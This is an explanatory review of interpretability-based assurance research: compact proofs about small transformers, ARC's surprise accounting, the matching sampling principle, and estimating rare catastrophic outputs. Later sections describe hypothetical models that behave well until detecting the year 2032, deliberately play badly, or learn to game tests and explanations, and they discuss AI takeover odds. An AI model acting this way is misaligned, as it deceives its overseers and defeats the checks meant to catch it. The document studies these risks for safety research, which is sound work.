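A "subcubic" proof also avoids going through every value of the third number. Attention depends mainly on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last, so the program can group all numbers that are smaller than the largest by at least a chosen gap and treat each as if it were as distracting as the worst of them. If another number falls within the gap, the program counts the sequence as an error.

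This proof needs an algebraic step to get a useful bound. Suppose the network's margin for the right answer contains the terms $y$ and $-y$, with $y$ between −1 and 1. They always cancel, but minimising each term separately gives −2, as interval arithmetic would. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of $y$ from one term into the other before minimising. Without this step, the average bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

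The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the head might attend to. The table is the product of four matrices, and its strongest pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times stronger than the next. A program can calculate that pattern exactly and bound the rest without multiplying out the full table. It can treat the direct effect of the last number similarly.

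The table below gives the average results for K = 4, where $v$ is the vocabulary size and $d$ is the network's internal width, here 32. Gross and colleagues rounded the operation counts to powers of two.

| Proof | How the work grows | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $v^{K+1}Kd$ | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $v^3K^2$ | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | $v^2K^2 + v^2d$ | 2 million | 70.2% |
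| Subcubic, main attention pattern only | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + v^2d$ | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same for the direct effect as well | $v^2K^2 + vd^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Subcubic, no matrix products for attention | $v^2K^2 + vd + v^2d$ | 2 million | 31.6% |

The first two steps down from brute force greatly reduce the computation. The last three rows save nothing at this size, and one of them requires more computation than the plain subcubic proof. According to the formulas, they would save computation on larger networks, but the term $v^2d$ would remain. That term comes from the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could not bound without multiplying out its matrices. They suspect this is because they do not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

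The cubic proof also works on longer sequences. It took under two minutes and gave average accuracy bounds of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20. Sampling is better for estimating how often the network fails on random sequences, and it gave an accuracy of 99.5% for the K = 20 networks. But the proof identifies groups of sequences on which the network never fails. Reweighting these groups gives a valid bound for another mix of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, though the bound may be poor. A sampling bound doesn't carry over to a different mix of inputs.

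### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *40*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Gross why researchers need proofs to grade explanations when they already have ablation tests. Gross answered that the whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, passes those tests perfectly. Counting components doesn't rule this out, because somebody could call the whole network one component. If a network never makes a mistake, "it computes the maximum" is a short and accurate description that doesn't explain how. Proof length deals with both problems, because a proof that runs the whole network on every input saves no work, and a proof that the network computes the maximum has to start from its weights.

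A proof must also account more strictly for whatever the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation sets the unexplained parts to zero or to an average, but a proof has to allow for the values that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Gross compared it to explaining how a person grows, where describing the growth processes would not be enough because one would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts as a poison. In the terms of *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a comparison of ways to judge interpretability research, the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

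Gross and colleagues counted the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained: about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the others in the table. Shorter proofs left fewer unexplained. This supports the measure less than it appears to, because the count reflects how much the program has to enumerate and so must rise with the running time.

Comparing networks within one type of proof, where the length stays the same, is more convincing. Some networks fit the explanation better because their attention tables come closer to a single pattern, and these networks tended to get tighter bounds. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds at K = 4, and 22% to 42% in the larger experiments.

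The measure is limited because it depends on the best proof anyone has found. A long proof may mean that nobody understands the network, or that nobody has found a good way to turn their understanding into inequalities. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about these networks.

### Structureless noise

Shorter proofs give weaker bounds mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftovers in the weights that have no pattern anyone can describe and no visible effect on the network's answers. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't check the signs has to allow for 100. If the result then goes through another matrix with its own unexplained errors, the allowances multiply.

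This happens quickly in the attention scores. After removing the main patterns from the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues found that the leftovers could change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. A number's score rises by about 7 with each step up in size, so the leftovers are harmless. But finding the 1.85 limit required multiplying out all four matrices, which the shorter proofs are supposed to avoid. Methods that needed less computation gave much looser limits.

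| Method | Limit on the leftover difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some and limit the rest row by row | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Limit everything row by row, multiplying no matrices | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices (their Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

A limit of 97 is equivalent to about 14 steps in size, so a proof that uses it cannot show that the head attends more to 40 than to 30. All 63 steps from the smallest number to the largest add up to only about 440, so with a limit of 2,732 the proof could not even rule out that the head attends most to the smallest number. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why such noise fails to build up.

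### Testing rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations that other researchers had published. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects as input and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible rearrangements form a mathematical group, and pairing them gives 14,400 possible inputs.

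Chughtai and colleagues had claimed that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices, but had not explained what the ReLUs do. Stander and colleagues had argued instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and treats all members of a class alike. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained had both properties.

Wu and colleagues found further structure connecting the two. The neurons correspond to pairs of points from a small set, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the objects shuffles these points among themselves. If a network followed this scheme exactly, its score for a candidate answer would depend only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so checking a single input would be enough. The proof builds this idealised network from the real one's weights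 and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins. It then certifies every input on which the real network's scores differ from the idealised network's by less than that margin.

Wu and colleagues ran this proof on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for brute force, and the speedup should grow with the size of the group. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average bound across all 100 was only 50.4%, because most of the others got a bound of zero. A proof based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network.

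This shows that nobody has yet used the coset explanation to account for the networks' accuracy. It doesn't refute the explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The observations behind it are correct, and a cleverer translation into inequalities might have given a better bound. Stander and colleagues had offered experiments that intervened on the networks as support for the explanation, but these had not revealed the gap. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that cannot work by cosets and got results in the same direction.

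When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which the new proof gave poor bounds, they found that many did not follow their scheme. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied from pair to pair. Without these 45 networks, the average bound was 91.7%. That figure is not an independent test, because they looked for the deviations only after the proof had failed. Their explanation is better supported by the fact that it solves an old puzzle. Networks learn one of two matrix representations far more often than the other, although both are four-dimensional. Under the new scheme, the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

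### Attempts to go further

Yip and colleagues extended the method to networks that do addition on a clock face. They found that the ReLU neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin rectangles estimates the area under a curve. Gross told Filan that the study's bounds are loose at the step researchers don't understand, since no one can explain why the network's rectangles approximate the integral so well.

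In March 2025 Gross was also supervising a project on a small language model that used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on all of a model's layers at once. A proof would assume that the crosscoder describes the model correctly, then bound its reconstruction error and the strength of the interaction between each pair of features. The aim was to find the interactions that would contribute most to the error, because a list of features leaves them out. Gross did not expect a real guarantee. The bounds would almost certainly be too loose to guarantee anything unless there were nearly as many features as data points, and it was unclear whether the method would even take less compute than running the model on every input.

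There is little sign of progress on larger models since then. The reading list for a seminar with the same title as the original paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jaburi, 2026), contained only the studies on finding the largest of K numbers and on rearrangements.

### Is proof too strict for large networks?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on K numbers, concluded from it that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof must account for every way in which a network's parts could interact, including interactions that play no role in its behaviour. Showing that they play no role means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, the digits of π look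 random, but no one has proved that each digit appears equally often. ARC would rather assume a lack of structure until somebody finds some. Its heuristic estimate for the same small networks is much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs are.

The comparison with π is not quite fair to proof, because no amount of calculation can check infinitely many digits, but a network has finitely many weights. For the networks with one attention head, multiplying four matrices is enough to determine how large the leftovers are. Filan raised a version of this objection with Gross, asking why anyone would avoid multiplying matrices when it takes less compute than trying every input. Gross agreed that it is feasible even in large models, as long as nothing comes between the matrices. But most networks put ReLUs or similar functions between them, which brings back the case splitting that slows verifiers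 down and can take as much compute as running the model on every input.

ARC's other examples include cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data by a fixed procedure. These are a better comparison because, like neural networks, they are finite, and nobody knows a shortcut. The argument is plausible, but it relies on analogies and on the loose bounds for one very small design, so it does not establish that large networks have no short proofs.

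The people who work on compact proofs accept much of this. In the 2024 paper, Gross and colleagues leave open whether the method can scale, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic ones. They argue that the difficulties in proving things about a network are difficulties in understanding it, so the proofs at least show where the understanding is missing. A year later, Gross told Filan that proofs about deployed models as they stand will not happen, except for proofs that amount to running the model and skipping a few near-duplicate inputs.

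Gross disagrees with ARC about what would be possible if developers were willing to change the model. They could train it further to suppress noise that serves no function. Other noise is harder to remove because it comes from circuits that matter elsewhere. Large networks seem to rely on the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space barely overlap. Checking this for a given set of directions requires comparing every pair, but if the network used directions chosen by a systematic rule, one could use the rule to prove a limit on their overlap. Gross saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up in this way, but expected it to be very difficult. Nobody has tried it on a large model, and image classifiers trained to be easier to verify lose a good deal of accuracy.

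Even a successful proof is useful only if it proves a worthwhile property. Filan objected that a bound on average performance gives little information about rare catastrophes or about outputs that merely look good. Gross proposed proving a broader claim, for example that a second model would judge the first model's output harmless on every text up to a certain length. Gross thought the second model need not be very trustworthy, because a short enough proof would reveal what makes the outputs look harmless, and people could then judge whether they are. This approach depends heavily on the proof being short enough to learn from, and keeping proofs that short has so far failed to scale.

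### What AI provers change

Gross and colleagues call a proof compact if it is quick to check, no matter how long it took to study the network and find the proof. AI systems that write proofs reduce the work of finding them. In early 2025 Gross already thought the leading models could reason well enough for most proofs about ordinary software, and by the end of 2026 such systems had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics.

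AI provers could remove much of the drudgery from compact proofs. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into the error terms, and that much the same error calculations recurred in all three studies on small networks. An AI prover could also turn the pen-and-paper arguments into a form that a computer can check. Proofs would also make a good target for automated interpretability, because we can grade an AI's understanding by the length and bound of a valid proof it produces, whereas we have to decide whether to believe the label it gives a neuron.

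However, the network, the property and the rules of proof determine how short a proof of a given bound can be. If the shortest proof is about as long as running the model on every input, no prover can find a shorter one. Checking a proof can also take too long. Gross's doctoral thesis includes a proof about software that would have taken more than 4 million years to check, though Gross attributes almost all of that time to inefficient proof-checking software.

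But no one knows how long the shortest proofs are, even for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers. The known proofs, which people found by hand, only set an upper limit on that length. The bounds on the attention noise ranged from 5.67 to 2,732 for the same matrices, depending on which inequality the researchers used and how much they multiplied out. A better inequality might lower the bounds that are quick to compute, and AI provers could search for one far more widely than people have. Gross also said that checking quickly whether many random directions overlap would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, where AI might help too. If extensive searches of this kind kept failing on small networks, that would be better evidence for ARC's position than the comparison with π.

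## Estimates that replace proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes by default that the parts of a system are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and calls this the presumption of independence. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit has three inputs, A, B and C, each true half the time, and it outputs TRUE if "A and B" and "B and C" both hold. Each pair holds a quarter of the time, so if we treat the pairs as unrelated, we estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE 1 time in 16. Once somebody points out that both pairs contain B, we can correct the estimate to 1 in 8, because the circuit outputs TRUE only when all three inputs are true.

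The first estimate was available immediately, but it was wrong by a factor of two until someone noticed the B. ARC calls this kind of best guess a heuristic explanation, and hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer feeds a curve-detecting neuron in a later one, they conclude that the first helps to activate the second. They assume that no other neuron cancels the effect because nobody has found one that does, but they haven't proved it. ARC wants to turn this reasoning into algorithms that produce numerical estimates.

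### Counting surprise

ARC scores a heuristic explanation by how surprising the network's behaviour remains to someone who has it. It calls the method surprise accounting and measures surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

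The first part counts the choices in the explanation that worked out for no apparent reason. Without it, one could explain anything by listing what happened.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two separate halves, top and bottom, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on every input anyone tries.

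With no explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE. Getting TRUE every time is like 256 coins all landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.

Now we notice that the final gate is an OR. An OR of two unrelated inputs is true three quarters of the time, so each TRUE is less surprising. Recording that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. The total is $1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 107.25 bits.

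Next we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT, the other half doesn't. In all later layers the two halves match. Describing this for all 15 pairs of positions takes 15 more bits. Corresponding values in the two halves are always opposite after the first layer, so their correlation is −1. We haven't yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates, so we assume they are random, which means each layer of them halves the correlation. It is −0.125 when the two results reach the final OR. An OR outputs FALSE only when both its inputs are false, which happens less often when the inputs tend slightly to disagree, so the estimated chance of TRUE rises from 75% to 78.125%. The total is $16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125)$, or about 107.17 bits.

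Finally, we notice that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Stating this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. We now know that the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, and since "something or its opposite" is always true, nothing is left to explain.

| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Bits left over | Total |
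|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The two parts of the score correspond to a proof's length and the tightness of its bound, but they have the same units, so we can add them and compare any two explanations by their totals. The score also helps us judge when to stop looking for more structure. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half from it by rule, so no further structure should exist. For a trained network, we would compare the total with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect this in general.

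The third row of the table shows that a partial explanation can mislead even when everything in it is correct. At that point, the best guess is still that about 56 of the 256 inputs give FALSE, when none do. The row also suggests that explanations may be hard to find in the way ARC hopes to, by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to lower the total. Noticing the pattern of NOTs, which is half of the full answer, lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

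### The matching sampling principle

We can use a score to rank explanations and still not know when one is good enough to use. Since 2025, ARC's standard has been that an estimate deduced from a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random tests that take the same amount of computation.

Suppose a network $M$ with weights $\theta$ takes a random input $x$, and we want its average output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of catastrophe. Averaging over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires 10,000 runs. ARC's first attempt at a principle was that an estimator $G$, given the weights and a short explanation called $\pi$, could always match the accuracy of this sampling in the same time. "Short" means no longer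 than the list of weights, up to a constant factor.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. If the true average is 0.42, an explanation that just states "0.42" is short, quick to read and perfectly accurate without explaining anything.

To close the loophole, ARC splits the network's input into a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The explanation has to be the same for every context, and the estimator must then predict the average output for a context picked at random. If the context is a string of 100 bits, there are $2^{100}$ possible answers, far too many to write in the space allowed. An explanation can then succeed only by containing something that helps with most contexts. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation, such that for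 every $\varepsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

and the estimator runs in time $O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, which is the time that $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs would take. The error bound holds on average over contexts. ARC can't ask for accuracy on every context, because a context could itself encode an arbitrary program that the explanation doesn't cover.

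The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not managed to define formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose an explanation implies that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator then checks 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because nothing in the network's known structure implies that the other inputs behave like these. ARC defends this seemingly perverse answer by arguing that a run of 100 ones must have a reason, and that the explanation should contain it.

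ARC wants its estimator only to match sampling, because some facts about a network are true by chance and have no deeper explanation. A network might depend on just 10 of its input bits and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can identify the 10 bits that matter, but the estimator still has to go through the combinations, and if it has time for only half of them, it does little better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

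### Rare events

For rare catastrophes, we have to rely mostly on that hope, because the error bound requires almost nothing. If an event has probability $p$, the variance of the output is about $p$, so the principle allows a squared error of about $\varepsilon^2 p$. An estimator that always answers "zero" has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $\varepsilon^2$. With a budget of 10,000 runs, this estimator meets the bound for any event rarer than about one in 10,000. Sampling is nearly useless for such events, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that an estimator is useful.

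ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three events to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Measuring that directly would take about $10^{18}$ random runs. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the catastrophe requires these three independent events can instead measure each one separately, with about three million runs in all.

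Multiplying the probabilities requires far fewer runs, but it works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose that one input in a trillion triggers all three conditions at once. This would change each condition's probability by only a millionth of its value, and three million runs would almost certainly not include such an input. Yet the true probability of catastrophe would be about $10^{-12}$, a million times the estimate. As multiplication makes an estimate smaller, even rarer correlations can make it badly wrong.

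Very small probabilities matter because circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that repeatedly checks whether it is 2032 and behaves well until it is. Testers could feed it forged newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect an inconsistency, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, testers wouldn't need a convincing forgery. They could randomise the details they were unsure of and estimate how likely the model is to misbehave somewhere in that large set of inputs. The estimator might find from the weights that three neurons each check a different detail and that the model misbehaves if all three are active, even if nobody has found an input that activates all three.

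Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried low-probability estimation on real but tiny language models, with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens, and the "catastrophe" was the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They ran each model a billion times to find the true probabilities.

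Their best method based on the model's internals runs the model on some inputs, splits each final set of activations into two parts, and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. This beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which doesn't require understanding the model, beat both. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects the estimate for that bias. When someone in the audience asked in what sense the activation-splitting method looked inside the model, Hilton agreed that it uses only the last layer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a deeper analysis could do.

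### Random networks

ARC then turned to networks simple enough to analyse fully. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-layer perceptrons with random weights, as they have before training. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, using its weights and without running it.

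Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution of each layer's activations with cumulants and uses them to compute the next layer's cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average activations. Second-order cumulants describe how much each neuron varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. Higher-order cumulants involve three or more activations at a time and measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

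If a ReLU neuron's total, before the ReLU, follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, a short integral shows that its output has average $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ and variance about 0.34. Doing this for every neuron gives the averages and variances after the ReLUs. Simple formulas then give the averages and variances after multiplying by the next layer's weights, and these steps are repeated for each layer up to the output.

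The method makes an error at each ReLU layer because the totals don't follow a bell curve exactly. In a wide random network, however, they come close because each total is a sum of many small contributions. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, its squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$.

ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but that version did not perform as well as sampling. Two different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, so a rough approximation of their relationship causes little error. The same approximation is poor when a neuron is paired with itself, because that correlation is perfect. Wu and colleagues calculate the terms with repeated neurons separately. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

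Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, since each run multiplies by $n \times n$ tables of weights and there are $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a high enough target accuracy, and polynomials in place of ReLUs. It also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be before cumulant propagation is faster than sampling.

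Wu and colleagues therefore tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using the average of about 17 billion runs as the true value. With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The test on rare events is closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that a neuron outputs 1 if its total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as $N = 5{,}695$ runs. For events 100 times rarer than $1/N$, about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling would usually produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero. Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than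 $1/N$.

This method succeeds at estimating what sampling cannot. But these events are rare because they lie in the tail of a distribution that the method describes well. A model trained to misbehave on a secret string is different, because its typical activations may contain no sign of what the string does.

The method also has limits within random networks. Its error grows roughly as the number of layers to the power $K$, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. At eight hidden layers, the most detailed version ($K = 4$) did worse than sampling. The method also does poorly in narrow networks. Its savings are in arithmetic operations, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that it often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

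In June 2026 ARC opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on the method for networks with eight hidden layers, where it performs poorly. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes even the work on untrained networks as incomplete. ARC has also matched sampling on several other random problems, including some versions of 3SAT (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*).

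ARC had also hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal criterion. It thought the right estimator might always beat sampling by at least a small, specified margin. Researchers or AI systems could then search for estimators with that margin without having to define "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. They call it a small negative update on ARC's programme. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. But one of the principle's three requirements, that the estimator be mechanistic, still has no formal definition, so for now ARC has to judge what satisfies it.

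### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its result for untrained networks, which nobody needs a guarantee about, to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so if researchers can update an estimate after each step of training, they will eventually have one for the trained network. In the full plan, as Winer describes it, software would record structure as it appears in the weights during training. The estimator would use that record to calculate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the model to lower that probability. ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much compute to find as the model takes to train.

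Cumulant propagation alone can't do this, because training can make particular high-order relationships important, and the method drops them. Wu and colleagues did use it to train a very small network to imitate a random one, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained, but it had not finished a method for them.

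The trained networks that ARC wants to explain are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, it does not fully understand one with 432. In August 2026 Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and had just returned to lead it, wrote in a reply to *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

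Real inputs are another obstacle. The theorems apply to noise with a known formula, but no formula is known for what people type into a chatbot, only a very large collection of examples. ARC's plan also needs a mathematical definition of catastrophe, which it lacks. Critics found the same gap in the plans to prove whole systems safe.

### What assurance an estimate gives

A heuristic estimate has neither the certainty of a proof nor the confidence level of a sampling bound, and the number doesn't show how much structure the estimate leaves out. Researchers can check estimates for common events by sampling. The approach is meant for rare events, though, and researchers can check those estimates only on toy models small enough to run billions of times.

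Meeting the matching sampling principle would improve on this, because the principle bounds the average error. A developer could then say that the procedure is accurate on average over contexts and, in the version meant for practical use, over the random choices made in training, but could not bound the error for one particular model. The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC defends this by pointing out that some true facts about a network, such as that training happened to select unusually unlucky weights, have no short proof. The estimator would rely on the procedure that produced the explanation, so it could not detect a backdoor that the procedure missed.

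People couldn't check the explanation by reading it either, because ARC expects it to be a mathematical object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. Christiano said that an explanation of a chess program would let you estimate how often the program wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games, but wouldn't let you teach anyone the rules of chess. If the program were deliberately playing badly in certain games, the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games, but the output wouldn't include a statement that the program was playing badly on purpose.

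An estimate that comes without an explanation of the model avoids one source of false confidence, since nobody can mistake a plausible explanation for real understanding. But a figure like $10^{-18}$ can be just as persuasive, and a reader would have no independent way to judge whether to believe it.

### Christiano's odds, and the replies

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The plan depends on two assumptions. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means not much harder than training it. Christiano thinks this second assumption is less than 50% likely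 to be true.

These are one person's judgements, in a post that also advertises jobs at ARC. Still, 10% is a modest figure for a director to publish. Christiano's case for working on the plan anyway is that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, and that ARC's approach is the best single backup. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. In November 2026, Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

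One reply to the August post dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P = NP. This seems right for the matching sampling principle. Detecting a single bad input among $2^n$ by sampling takes about $2^n$ runs, and the principle allows the estimator the same amount of time, so it doesn't imply a fast solution to hard puzzles. But the larger hope, of doing far better than sampling on trained networks, assumes that trained networks are easier to analyse than the logic puzzles used in hardness proofs, which nobody has established.

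Another commenter asked why a model that learns to game its tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanation. Christiano answered that a model can behave in training just as a well-behaved model would, so a score based on that behaviour can't tell the two apart, whereas a score based on the mechanism can depend on what the model would do elsewhere. This is a good reason to want such a score, but it doesn't show that the score would remain reliable if a model were trained against it. Christiano said that ARC would still have to analyse the case of a model working to defeat the score.

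The deepest objection is that alignment may not be a property of the computation at all. Whether an action serves somebody's intentions depends on what they meant, what they were mistaken about and whom else it affects, and a commenter argued that no fact about the weights settles these questions. Christiano accepts part of this. ARC's present work covers only phenomena with exact definitions, and it plans to study next what people could observe, such as whether an investigation of an incident would find that something had gone horribly wrong. That leaves out a takeover so thorough that an investigation would find nothing. For such cases, ARC would need to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, and Christiano says the account of how to do this is far from complete.

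## Proofs that an explanation can fit and still mislead

Researchers usually accept an explanation of a neural network because it passes a test. For example, a circuit gives the same answers as the network, or changing a component changes the output as predicted. Theorems and exhaustive searches show that an explanation can pass such a test perfectly and still mislead people about the network.

### Importance scores

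The simplest explanations score how much each of a model's inputs contributed to one output. Researchers call this feature attribution, where "features" means the inputs, not anything inside the model. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might give income a large score and the applicant's age a score of zero. The applicant would naturally conclude that a different income would affect the decision and a slightly different age would not. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline. The baseline may be a single reference input, such as an all-black image, or a sample of the training data.

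Both methods are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

A method that scores each input's contribution to a model's output is complete if the scores add up to the difference between that output and a baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with both properties can be no better than random guessing for predicting how a model behaves near an input.

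We can see why using models with one input. Take a baseline of 0 and let $f(x) = x$. Let $g$ rise as $3x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then fall as $2 - x$. Two neurons can compute $g$ for positive $x$, as $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$. Let $h$ fall as $-x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then rise as $x - 1$. We want to explain each model's output at $x = 1$. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

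| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| $h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | output rises |

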